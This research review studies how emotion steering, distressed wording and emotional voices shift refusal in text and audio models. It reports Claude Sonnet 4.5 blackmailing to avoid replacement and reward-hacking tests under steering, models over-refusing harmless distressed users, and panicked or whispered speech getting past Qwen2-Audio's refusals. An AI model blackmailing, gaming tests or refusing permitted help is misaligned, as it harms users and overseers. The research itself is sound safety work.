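Sun and colleagues steered the models by adding α times each layer's axis to the activations at every token position. The table shows how often three models refused requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Arousal strength α | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | – | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| −0.45 | about 94% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
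| −0.30 | 93.5% | – | – |
| 0 | 86.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | – | – |
| +0.45 | about 5% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| +1.00 | – | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| +3.00 | – | 67.0% | 67.0% |

Most of these rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a test of 200 requests. With 200 requests, Llama's drop of 27 points at +0.30 has a 95 percent interval of about 8 points either way, so chance doesn't explain it. Steering along random directions kept refusal within 2 to 3 points of its normal rate, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the drop either.

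The drop to 5 percent at +0.45 is much harder to interpret, because between 29 and 71 percent of the outputs under arousal steering at that strength were degenerate, meaning the text had broken down. If degenerate outputs counted as non-refusals, as few as 24 percent of requests may have received a coherent answer. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2 percent of outputs were degenerate, and scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following fell by less than 2 points.

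The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner, because its refusal rate fell by 22.5 points at +3.00 with only 0.5 percent of outputs degenerate. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell by the same amount, but its degenerate outputs rose from 2 to 17 percent, which could account for up to two thirds of that drop. The Qwen models needed steering strengths about seven times as large as Llama did. This doesn't necessarily make them more robust, because α is an absolute length, and the same α has less effect in a model whose activations are longer.

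Lowering arousal also made the models refuse harmless requests more often, so it doesn't simply make them safer. Steering toward negative valence also increased such refusals, raising Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 8 to 55 percent, while steering toward positive valence lowered it to 2 percent. On the other benchmarks, valence had a less consistent effect than arousal.

### Whether the axis represents arousal

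Steering along the arousal axis changes the tone of what Llama writes. On 130 open-ended prompts, steering upward raised the text's arousal score by 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5, as rated by an automatic scorer. Steering downward lowered the score by only 0.16, whereas valence steering moved the valence score by about 0.75 in either direction.

Sun and colleagues also projected 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the results with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's ratings. The researchers point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. But when the models were asked to rate the same words for arousal, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.44 to 0.55, so the lack of context can't be the whole explanation, and the models must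 have information about a word's arousal that the axis doesn't capture.

The choice of emotions may explain part of the mismatch. Llama rated only two of the 27 emotions, sadness and disappointment, below zero for arousal. The next lowest were relief, remorse and grief, and the list has nothing like serenity or contentment. The low end of the axis therefore comes mostly from comments by people who were sad, let down or sorry. Refusals often have the same regretful tone, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Pushing a model toward this end could make it refuse more by making it apologetic rather than calm. Replacing the model's ratings with human ones improved the fit for arousal from 0.87 to 0.95, but the emotions were the same, so the list still lacked states like serenity and contentment.

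The results for single emotions also conflict with a simple account based on arousal. Llama refused more harmful requests when steered with the vector for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy or sadness. At a strength of 0.20, it refused 94 to 96 percent of them, compared with 86.5 percent without steering. Excitement has the highest arousal of all 27 emotions and strongly positive valence, so it should have lowered refusal if the two axes explained the effect.

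One possible explanation is that each emotion vector has two parts:

v(e) = m + d(e)

Here m is the average of all 27 vectors, which captures how emotional comments differ from neutral ones, and d(e) is what distinguishes emotion e from the others. Adding any emotion vector adds m, but arousal steering largely leaves it out because the researchers subtracted m before fitting the axes. If m raises refusal, every emotion vector could raise refusal even though the arousal axis lowers it. Steering with m alone would test whether m raises refusal.

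Emotion vectors often change more than the emotion of the text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), raters placed joy-steered and anger-steered text more than six points apart on a ten-point valence scale, but steering toward anger also made the text exceptionally profane. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion steering made Qwen models produce Chinese tokens and a Gemma model produce emoji.

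Style changes unrelated to emotion can also weaken refusal. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a vector that mainly shortens answers made attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeed more often. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering models to answer in JSON lowered their refusal rates on harmful requests. Random directions are therefore a weak control for a claim about arousal. Better controls would be axes for formality, length or format that change the text as strongly as the arousal axis does.

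### Nearly at right angles to the refusal direction

The arousal axis affects refusal far more than a random direction does, though it is hardly closer to the refusal direction. To test whether the arousal axis works by moving activations along the refusal direction, Sun and colleagues extracted a refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method. It was 86.5 degrees from the plane that contains the valence and arousal axes. Its cosine similarity with the arousal axis was only −0.021, and two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.

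This is surprising given other steering research. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness in six text models. They measured how much each vector changed the success rate of a simple jailbreak and compared that change with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. In five of the models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that opposed the refusal direction made the jailbreak succeed more often. The trait a vector represented predicted its effect less well. Removing the part of a vector that lay along the refusal direction also reduced its effect on safety. Based on these results, Sun and colleagues' arousal axis should have almost no effect.

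But the pattern has exceptions. It didn't appear in Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model Li and colleagues tested. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that even steering in random directions made Llama 3.1-8B give harmful answers to 4.6 percent of requests on average, up from none. Their judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain the increase. They also found that sparse autoencoder features that weakened refusal had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. They suggest that such steering interferes with how refusal forms in the early and middle layers.

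Arousal steering could work in a similar way. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that later layers can mix orthogonal directions, so a push along the arousal axis at layer 10 might become a change along the refusal direction at layer 16. The push could instead act on another direction in the refusal cone. Recording the projection onto the refusal direction at every layer during arousal steering would help distinguish these possibilities.

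Steering along the refusal direction also has a much larger effect than steering along the arousal axis. At a strength of 0.30, steering against the refusal direction cut refusals of HarmBench requests to 2.0 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for the arousal axis. Steering toward it at 0.45 made Llama refuse 94.4 percent of the harmless XSTest questions.

### Whether the opening words carry the effect

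Sun and colleagues propose a different route, which they call lexical mediation. In their account, refusals and helpful answers tend to open with words that differ in emotional tone. Steering the tone makes some of these openers more likely, and the opener then influences whether the rest of the answer is a refusal. In Llama, 83.4 percent of refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6 percent of compliant answers, and 19.1 percent of compliant answers began with "Here".

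The researchers measured the log-odds of refusal openers against compliance openers. This measure has the same form as the first-token refusal margin G but uses different words.

| Arousal strength | Change in log-odds | Probability of a refusal opener | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | +5.20 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | +1.89 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | −2.18 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
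| +0.30 | −5.63 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

The openers and the refusals clearly change together, but anything that makes a model less likely to refuse will also make it less likely to start with "I can't". The table is therefore equally consistent with lexical mediation and with an earlier change in the decision.

To test for causation, the researchers picked 21 tokens typical of refusal or compliance. They recorded these tokens' logits at the first position of the answer and held them fixed at every later position. Without any steering, this cut Llama's refusal rate from 86.5 to 26.0 percent. Doing the same with 21 random tokens had no effect.

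This result shows that a normal refusal requires the model to adjust those words' logits as it writes, but the test may also have made the text incoherent. "I" usually has a very high logit at the start of a refusal. If it keeps that logit at the next position, the model could write "I" again, and a string of repeated words may not count as a refusal. Random tokens are a poor comparison because most would never have appeared in the answer anyway. Common words unrelated to refusal would be a fairer control.

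The clamping test also fits poorly with the claim that steering works through later changes to these tokens. Lowering arousal at a strength of 0.10 raised refusal by 3.5 points with normal logits (from 86.5 to 90.0 percent) and by 18 points with clamped logits (from 26.0 to 44.0 percent). The steering effect therefore grew under clamping, although Sun and colleagues describe it as collapsing. Steering could still work through the first token, because the clamped values came from the first position, where steering had already changed them.

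The researchers then searched the model's output weights, which hold one vector for each token, for a direct link between arousal and the openers. The refusal tokens averaged −0.011 on the valence axis and −0.007 on the arousal axis, while the compliance tokens averaged 0.012 and about 0. The two groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. If this geometry explained the behaviour, valence steering should control refusal better than arousal steering, but it doesn't.

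The difference in arousal is also tiny. If a push of 0.30 at each of Llama's 32 layers added up fully, the total would be 9.6. Multiplied by 0.007, that would shift the log-odds by about 0.07, whereas the measured shift was 5.63. This calculation omits the rescaling before the model's output step, but rescaling would have to enlarge the effect about 80 times to close the gap. Most of the influence must therefore come from how later layers respond to the push.

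Individual neurons also account for little of the effect. The researchers found the MLP neurons whose output most favours refusal tokens and switched them off. Switching off the top 50 cut refusals by about 2 percent, and the top 500 by about 5 percent, compared with half a percent either way for random neurons.

Lexical mediation therefore remains a plausible description of the last step, in which a few opening words commit the model to refusing or helping. But the evidence doesn't establish that steering affects those words because of their emotional tone, and Sun and colleagues allow for other mechanisms. A more decisive experiment would force steered and unsteered answers to begin with the same word. If steering still changed the refusal rate, its effect couldn't depend on the choice of that word.

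*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows that an emotional representation can influence a model's decision through stored activations alone. Berg and Kaiser had models write short passages about two meaningless "zones", such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They ran the finished text through the model again, adding a valence vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then switched the vector off and asked which zone the model would continue in. The text was identical in every condition, but the models favoured a zone more when the vector added to its passages was more positive. The effect was robust in five of seven models, including Llama 3.1-8B, and was much smaller when random directions replaced the valence vector. However, choosing between zones is very different from refusing a request.

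### What the first-token margin may be measuring

If tone affects the opening words independently of the decision to refuse, G will partly measure tone. A sympathetic opening can look like a refusal, and a cheerful exchange may lower G without making the model more likely to assist with a crime.

If panic lowers G just as much for harmless requests, a general change in tone is a reasonable explanation. Researchers can also recalculate G without the most emotional openers, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". *EmoRSS* scores both the first token and the full response.

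### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested emotion steering on more complex behaviour in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who feels the emotion, and told it not to name the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, then subtracted the average across all emotions. This removes whatever the emotions have in common, which Sun and colleagues' emotion vectors keep. Finally, they removed the main directions of variation found in neutral conversations.

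The first principal component of these vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and the second at 0.66 with their ratings of arousal. The vectors respond to meaning, not only to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, increasing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation of the "terrified" vector.

The researchers steered with these vectors in three case studies, on blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy. In the blackmail test, the model acts as an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Reward hacking here means passing a programming test with a trick that defeats the test's purpose. The table gives results at a steering strength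 of 0.05, which is 5 percent of the typical length of an activation. The reward-hacking figures are for one programming task.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5 percent when the researchers steered the model strongly away from "desperate" to about 70 percent when they steered it strongly toward "desperate". In the example they describe in detail, the model steered toward "desperate" cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. This fits Berg and Kaiser's finding that emotional vectors can influence behaviour without emotional words.

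Valence didn't explain the blackmail results, because steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A simple scale from calm to activated doesn't fully explain them either, because more intensity didn't always mean more blackmail. Steering toward "angry" raised blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then lowered it, apparently because strong anger disrupted planning. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

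The sycophancy results for Claude and Llama conflict. In Claude, steering toward "calm", "happy" or "loving" increased sycophancy. In Llama, Sun and colleagues found that lowering arousal reduced it, cutting the share of answers that matched the user's political opinion from 78 to 61 percent. The different tests may explain the conflict, since Claude was responding to implausible claims and Llama was answering multiple-choice questions. Another possible explanation is that the low end of Llama's arousal axis represents sadness more than calm.

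Refusal wasn't one of the three behaviours in the case studies, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "angry" vector was active when Claude refused harmful requests, such as one to exploit children's brain development. When another user asked how to get more engagement from young, low-income players who spent heavily on a game of chance, the vector was active while the model reasoned about the harm and somewhat less active once it refused. Anger is a high-arousal emotion, so refusal doesn't always go with low arousal. This agrees with the finding that adding the anger vector made Llama refuse more.

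Even so, safety training may have created a link between refusal and a subdued tone. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base version, which had learned only to predict text. Training it as an assistant increased the activation of vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced that of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". Models learn to refuse in the same stage of training, so they could come to associate refusal with a subdued tone. The researchers didn't test this, and any such link might differ between developers' models.

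### Where text models process emotion, and whose emotion it is

Studies of the components behind emotion in language models suggest that it develops over many layers. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) used texts without emotion words to trace six basic emotions in Llama 3.2-3B to particular neurons and attention heads. Adjusting these components together across layers made the model express the chosen emotion more than 99 percent of the time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found that models rely on specific regions of the network to infer a person's emotion from a text. They also changed the models' representations of appraisals, which are judgments about an event, such as who is to blame for it, that give rise to an emotion. The models' outputs then shifted as psychological theory predicts.

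Expressing an emotion and recognising someone else's may involve different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues created conversations in which the user and the assistant felt different emotions, and extracted separate vectors for each. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's, whether the current speaker was the user or the assistant. The vectors they used for steering, which came from stories, were closer to the current speaker's.

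On eight test prompts, the emotions active at the last token before Claude's answer correlated at 0.87 with those in the answer, but at only 0.11 with those at the end of the user's message. Researchers measure G at that last token, where Claude's activations mostly reflect the tone of the coming reply. Steering toward panic would therefore make the model's own reply more panicked, whereas a panicked caller would mainly activate the directions for the other speaker's emotion. If audio-language models are organised in the same way, a caller's panic could affect refusal very differently from steering toward panic.

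## Measuring how emotional wording and voice shift the refusal signal

Steering changes the emotion in a model's activations directly, whereas a frightened user changes only the input. To measure the effect of emotional input, researchers run a neutral and an emotional version of the same request and compare the activations. They have done this for distressed wording in two text models and for emotional speech in one audio-language model. The text models refused more harmless requests when the wording was distressed, but the audio model helped with more harmful requests when the voice sounded panicked.

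### From a shift to a share of the effect

For each request, the researcher subtracts the neutral activation from the emotional one and projects the difference onto the refusal direction:

Δq = u · (h(emotional) − h(neutral)) / σ

Here u is the unit-length refusal direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the projection over ordinary requests. A Δq of 0.5 means emotion moved the request half a standard deviation toward refusal.

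A shift can be easy to measure and still too small to affect the answer. The researcher therefore also steers the model a known distance along u and records how much the first-token refusal margin G changes per standard deviation. If that slope is s and emotion changed the margin by ΔG in total, then

share explained = s × Δq / ΔG

For example, a shift of −0.5 with a slope of 4 predicts that G falls by 2. If G actually fell by 2.5, the direction would account for 80 percent of the change.

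### Distress written into the request

*EmoRSS* adds a first-person sentence, either calm or distressed, to the start of 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests from four standard test sets. One distressed sentence is "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety as I put this into words", and the matching calm sentence describes composure. The 48 pairs of sentences cover six ways of expressing distress, including a knotted stomach and racing thoughts. A person and GPT-4o rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. Because the calm requests also have an opening sentence, the presence of one can't explain a difference between the calm and distressed versions.

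The researchers fitted their measurements on half of the requests and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the other half, 128 harmless and 128 harmful. To find a refusal direction, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict from the final position whether the model would refuse a calm request. They kept the most accurate probe, from layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen3, and used its weights as the direction.

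Distress moved harmless requests toward refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen3. Harmful requests hardly moved (−0.04 in Llama and +0.01 in Qwen3). The probe separated refused from answered requests almost perfectly, which implies that the two groups' averages are roughly 1.7 standard deviations apart if the groups are bell-shaped and equally large. Distress therefore moved a typical harmless request in Qwen3 by about an eighth of the distance between them.

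Averaged over three test sets, Qwen3's refusal rate on benign requests rose from 5.73 to 22.92 percent, and Llama's rose from 18.23 to 21.35 percent. Qwen3's total refusals went from 8 to 27 out of 128 requests and Llama's from 22 to 25, so the increase in Llama could easily be chance. Both models already gave almost no help with harmful requests, so distress could hardly make them stricter there.

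Qwen3's increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers estimated the rate with a rule that searches for refusal phrases near the start of an answer. When they classified the same 128 answers to distressed requests by content, only 18 failed to help. Ten of those offered only sympathy and eight refused outright. The rule must have misclassified at least nine helpful answers as refusals, presumably because they opened with something like "I'm sorry you're feeling this way". The true increase could be closer to 8 percentage points than to 17. In Llama, the phrase rule and the classification by content both gave 25 refusals.

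The effect also depends on where the distress appears. The researchers had Qwen3 rewrite the requests to put the distress in the request itself instead of a separate opening sentence. By the phrase rule, Qwen3 then refused 5.65 percent of the harmless requests, about the same as with calm openings, and Llama refused 7.26 percent. But distress still kept users from getting help, mostly without a refusal. Answers that offered only sympathy rose from 10 of 128 to 36 of 124 in Qwen3 and from 5 to 34 in Llama.

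### How much of the change the refusal direction explains

Steering Qwen3 one standard deviation toward refusal raised its first-token score by 0.41. The score has the same form as G but uses different word lists. A shift of 0.21 standard deviations should raise the score by 0.41 × 0.21, or about 0.09. Distress raised it by 3.23, so the direction explains about 3 percent of the change.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
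|---|---|---|
| Shift of harmless requests, in standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Change in first-token score per standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Predicted change | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Observed change | 0.73 | 3.23 |
| Share explained | 14% | 3% |

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, so that a fifth of the push has a fifth of the effect, and that distressed and calm requests respond to the push in the same way. Steering Qwen3 the same distance toward compliance lowered the score by 0.39, which is consistent with a linear change. The 0.21 comes from harmless requests only, while the 3.23 may include harmful ones. If the 3.23 averages equal numbers of both, the matching shift would be 0.11 and the predicted change 0.05, an even smaller share.

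The share is so low partly because this direction has little influence on the score. Steering Qwen3 equally far in a random direction raised the score by 0.26, so the refusal direction was only about 1.6 times as effective. Later layers may make little use of a direction found by a probe. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee's difference-in-means direction had hundreds of times the effect of a random one. A direction fitted that way might explain more of the effect of distress.

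The researchers read and changed only the final position at one layer, so distress can also affect the response through attention to the distressed sentence in later layers. Some of the 3.23 may reflect a more sympathetic tone instead of refusal. The score is a poor guide to refusal in any case, since it leaned toward refusal for 108 of Llama's 128 distressed harmless requests but the model refused only 25.

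### Correcting the shift and overcorrecting it

To allow for more than one refusal direction, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the chosen layer's activations. They selected the 32 of its 16,384 features whose directions were closest to the probe's. They calculated the average change distress caused in each feature, combined these changes into one vector, and subtracted that vector from the activations of distressed requests.

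At its natural size, this correction reduced the rise in Qwen3's first-token score by about a third, from 3.23 to 2.09. The benign refusal rate fell from 22.92 to 18.75 percent, reversing about a quarter of the increase. A correction of the same length built from random features lowered the rate to 21.35 percent. The two corrections differed by only three to five requests. In Llama, the correction changed the outcome of a single request. The refusal features seem to account for some of the effect in Qwen3, but the behavioural evidence is weak.

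Another control tests the estimate of 3 percent. The researchers steered distressed requests back along the probe's direction alone, by the same amount that the 32-feature correction moves them along it. In Qwen3, that amount is 59 percent of the measured shift, so the score should fall by 0.59 × 0.09, or about 0.05. It fell from 3.23 to 3.18. In Llama, the amount is 30 percent, and the score fell by 0.02, compared with a predicted 0.03. It therefore seems reasonable to assume linearity for shifts this small.

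The researchers then multiplied the correction by 20 in Llama and by 10 in Qwen3. The table shows the effect on refusals, harmful help and MMLU.

| Model | Benign refusal, distressed | Benign refusal, calm | Harmful requests answered, distressed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.35% | 18.23% | 0% | 58.4% |
| With 20 times the correction | 7.29% | 4.17% | 0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.92% | 5.73% | 0.52% | 65.0% |
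| With 10 times the correction | 7.29% | 6.25% | 2.08% | 61.5% |

These results are useful in practice, but they are weak evidence of what distress does inside the models. Along the probe's direction, the enlarged corrections push activations about six times as far toward compliance as distress had pushed them toward refusal. A push of that size can prevent refusals whatever their cause, and in Llama it reduced refusals of calm requests as much as refusals of distressed ones. The researchers caution against interpreting the enlarged corrections as cancelling the natural shift.

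The larger corrections also have drawbacks. Qwen3 helped with four harmful requests instead of one, and its drop in MMLU score was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Multipliers above 10 reduced its score much further while preventing few additional refusals. Restricting the correction to 32 features matters a great deal, because subtracting the entire average effect of distress from Llama's activations reduced benign refusals to 1.56 percent but also reduced MMLU accuracy to 24.1 percent, about what guessing among four answers would give.

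The number of distressed harmless requests that received a full, helpful answer also rose, from 98 to 112 in Llama and from 110 to 119 in Qwen3. But when the distress was part of the request itself, the correction left 33 of 34 sympathy-only answers in place in Llama and 31 of 36 in Qwen3. This makes sense if such answers don't depend on the refusal features.

A simpler approach is to have the model restate the request in neutral words and then answer the restatement. This lowered Qwen3's refusal rate on benign requests to 3.64 percent, but the model then helped with 7.81 percent of the harmful requests. It also removed the sympathy from nearly every answer. An ordinary prompt against over-refusal instead raised Qwen3's refusal rate on benign requests to 41.15 percent.

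### Panic, anger and speed in a synthetic voice

Qian and Li varied only the delivery of harmful requests, not the words. They took 100 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and used Microsoft's Azure software to synthesise each as speech in six styles. After removing five requests for mismatched transcripts, poor audio or duplicate content, they played the clips to Qwen2-Audio. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges called it harmful and it contained more than 50 tokens of substantive content.

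| Delivery | Unsafe answers out of 95 | Words per minute | Pitch variance compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panic | 38 | 185 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 35 | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding (a different voice) | 29 | 140 | 0.9 |
| Whisper | 28 | 120 | 0.4 |

The difference between panic and neutral is 36 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 points either way, so chance doesn't explain it. Neutral speech doesn't seem to have been unusually safe, because the same requests in writing also produced 4 unsafe answers.

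The other deliveries make it doubtful that panic itself is responsible. Whispering is slower than neutral speech and varies less in pitch, yet it raised unsafe answers to 28, and the remaining gap between whispering and panic could be chance. Every departure from plain reading had a large effect, which suggests that Qwen2-Audio refuses less reliably when speech sounds unlike the speech in its safety training. Qian and Li suggest this explanation for emotional speech. They also point out that the model may treat a distressed voice as a sign of a crisis that needs immediate help. Requests about self-harm were among the most vulnerable, with 10 of 15 producing an unsafe answer in at least one delivery. This fits the crisis explanation, but the number of requests is very small.

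Three people also recorded 20 requests with coached panic, and 25 of the 60 recordings led to unsafe answers. This is close to the result for synthetic speech, but without a rate for the same people speaking calmly, it doesn't show how much the panic contributed.

Qian and Li also added urgency, anger or authority to the text of the requests. Emotional wording read in a flat voice produced 11 unsafe answers out of 95, compared with 44 for neutral wording in an emotional voice and 48 for both together. However, the 44 includes every request that produced an unsafe answer in any of six deliveries, while the neutral baseline of 4 comes from one attempt per request. The panicked voice alone, with one attempt per request, produced 38, which is a fairer comparison. This is still more than three times the figure for emotional wording, so voice mattered more than wording in this model.

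### The internal measurements in Qwen2-Audio

Qian and Li also measured how delivery changed the projection onto a refusal direction at layer 14, using a separate set of 200 examples. The average projection was +0.42 for the neutral voice, −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for the commanding voice and −0.31 for panic. The refusal signal was weaker in the deliveries that produced more unsafe answers, as one would expect if delivery affects refusal by changing that signal.

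The match is only rough, because fast speech produced more unsafe answers than the commanding voice (32 against 29) but lowered the projection less. The projections also lack confidence intervals and separate figures for harmless requests. Without a measured slope from projection to output, nobody can calculate what share of the 34 extra unsafe answers the shift explains. Such a calculation is possible for the first-token score in *EmoRSS*.

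To test causation, the researchers looked for an attention head that both distinguishes harmful from refusal-related activations and responds strongly to panic. They multiplied the two measures for each head and chose the one with the highest product, head 11 in layer 14. On held-out examples, replacing its activations with ones from benign inputs made harmful answers less frequent, while random replacements changed little. The researchers report the direction of these effects but not their size, and they call the internal analysis exploratory.

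It is also unclear which model Qian and Li examined. They searched a grid of 28 layers with 28 heads each, but Qwen2-Audio has 32 layers with 32 heads each, according to *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya, 2026). *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as built on Qwen-7B. Qian and Li's grid fits Qwen2.5-7B, the language model inside the newer Qwen2.5-Omni. The dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B appear in *Reviser* (2026), a study of text editing.

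The mismatch could be a mistake in the description, a search that left out part of the network, or an analysis of a different model. The projections could still be correct if only the description is wrong, but if the analysis used a different model, they don't describe the one that gave the unsafe answers. The counts of unsafe answers don't depend on the grid, so they are much stronger evidence than the internal measurements.

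Qian and Li also tested a defence called Pro-Guard, which combines a check of the words, a detector for unusual delivery and a check of the model's response. With six deliveries per request, the full version cut the attack success rate from 46.3 to 3.2 percent and wrongly refused 2.0 percent of 500 harmless emotional recordings. A lighter version that doesn't need access to the model's logits had an attack success rate of 6.3 percent and wrongly refused 2.8 percent of the harmless recordings. But attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 10 percent of the time. Removing the check of the words weakened the defence more than removing the delivery detector did. The lighter version also uses Llama Guard 3, which is one of the three judges, so its results aren't fully independent of the judging.

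### Why an earlier test of the same model found almost no effect

Feng and colleagues also gave Qwen2-Audio harmful requests in emotional voices. The rate of unsafe answers was 1.5 percent for both the neutral and fearful voices and 1.2 percent for the angry voice. The angry voice also lowered the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 6.9 to 3.0 percent. Qian and Li found unsafe answers to 37 percent of angry requests and 40 percent of panicked ones.

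The two neutral rates, 1.5 and 4.2 percent, are much closer. Harder requests or more lenient judges would probably have raised the neutral rate too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Something else must be changing how strongly emotion affects the model.

One possible explanation is that Feng and colleagues added a text prompt telling the model to respond to the speech, while Qian and Li describe an attacker who can use only audio. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio for voice chat, where the user only speaks, and for audio analysis, where the user can also give written instructions about a recording. No setting switches between the two, so the model has to infer the use from the input. A written instruction could make it treat the clip more as a recording to analyse than as speech to answer. Models of this kind also tend to favour text over audio, so written text might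 directly reduce the influence of the voice.

The performances also differ in strength. Qian and Li's panicked voice is 23 percent faster than their neutral one and sometimes close to a scream. Feng and colleagues' fearful clips are only 6 percent shorter than their neutral ones, and their angry clips have the same average length. Feng and colleagues also had annotators reject clips that sounded unnatural, whereas Qian and Li checked acoustic measurements such as pitch and speed. If refusal weakens because a voice sounds unusual, clips that people accept as natural should weaken it less.

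Feng and colleagues have published their clips, so other researchers could test the first explanation by running the clips without the text prompt. If unsafe answers stayed rare, the voices would more likely explain the difference.

### Three results with different signs

The available results cover different combinations of emotion and harm, mostly in different models.

| Source of emotion | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
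|---|---|---|
| Distressed wording, two text models | More refusals, clearly only in Qwen3-8B | Almost no change |
| Emotional voice, audio-language models | Small changes in both directions | Many more unsafe answers in one test of Qwen2-Audio, almost no change in another |
| Steering toward high arousal, text models | Not comparable, but steering toward low arousal raised refusals | Fewer refusals |

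Panic and distress are both high in arousal, so if arousal itself lowered refusal, distressed wording should have lowered it too. Instead, distressed wording raised refusal for harmless requests. Steering with the fear vector also made Llama refuse more, and distressed wording may have more in common with that vector than with the arousal axis.

Wording and voice may convey different things. A user who writes "I feel deeply distressed" is telling the model that they may be vulnerable, and developers train models to be careful with vulnerable people. In one example from *EmoRSS*, Llama helped a calm user plan a fictional story about deception but refused the distressed user and suggested a mental health professional. A panicked voice doesn't put the emotion into words, and audio-language models often fail to name a speaker's emotion even when their activations contain it. A voice could therefore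 disrupt refusal without prompting the model to treat the speaker as vulnerable.

Alternatively, emotion may make it harder for a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The model would then refuse harmless requests more often and harmful ones less often, which matches both results. The internal shifts support this only weakly. In Llama, distress moved harmless requests toward refusal and harmful ones very slightly away from it, but in Qwen3 the harmful ones didn't move away at all.

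The most useful missing result is how a panicked voice affects models' responses to plainly harmless requests. Yang and colleagues came closest in *AOR-Bench*, where emotion had only small effects, but the speech in their clips sounds harmful without the background noise. Replacing a male voice with a female one lowered over-refusal by 8 points in Qwen3-Omni, more than either emotion did, so tests of emotion should use the same speaker throughout.

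### An experiment that crosses emotion with harm

One experiment could distinguish these explanations by testing a single model on harmful and harmless requests, each spoken in both a calm and a panicked voice. Foo and Lee's 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests would be a good starting point, since researchers would only need to record them again in each tone. The harmful and harmless requests differ in phrasing, but this matters less here because the experiment compares calm and panicked recordings of the same request.

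The central quantity is the interaction, which is the effect of panic on harmful requests minus its effect on harmless ones:

interaction = [G(harmful, panicked) − G(harmful, calm)] − [G(harmless, panicked) − G(harmless, calm)]

The numbers below are invented to show what different explanations predict.

| Explanation (invented values of G) | Harmful, calm | Harmful, panicked | Harmless, calm | Harmless, panicked | Interaction |
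|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic changes the tone of every opening | 4 | 2 | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| Panic weakens refusal of harmful requests only | 4 | 1 | −4 | −4 | −3 |
| Panic blurs harmful and harmless requests | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

Testing only harmful requests would show a lower G in all three rows, so it could not distinguish them. Including harmless requests shows whether panic lowers G for all requests, affects only harmful ones, or moves the two groups closer together.

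The experiment should include whispered and fast speech. If they have the same effect as panicked speech, the cause is unusual delivery rather than emotion. It should also include distressed wording read in a calm voice, so that researchers can compare the effects of wording and voice in the same model.

Measuring G shows whether refusal weakened, and patching can show where. Researchers would run the calm and panicked versions of a request, then repeat the panicked run while restoring part of the calm activation at one layer. To restore only the refusal signal, they would use

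x′ = x(panicked) + [u · (x(calm) − x(panicked))] u

and then calculate how much of the lost margin returns:

recovery = [G(patched) − G(panicked)] / [G(calm) − G(panicked)]

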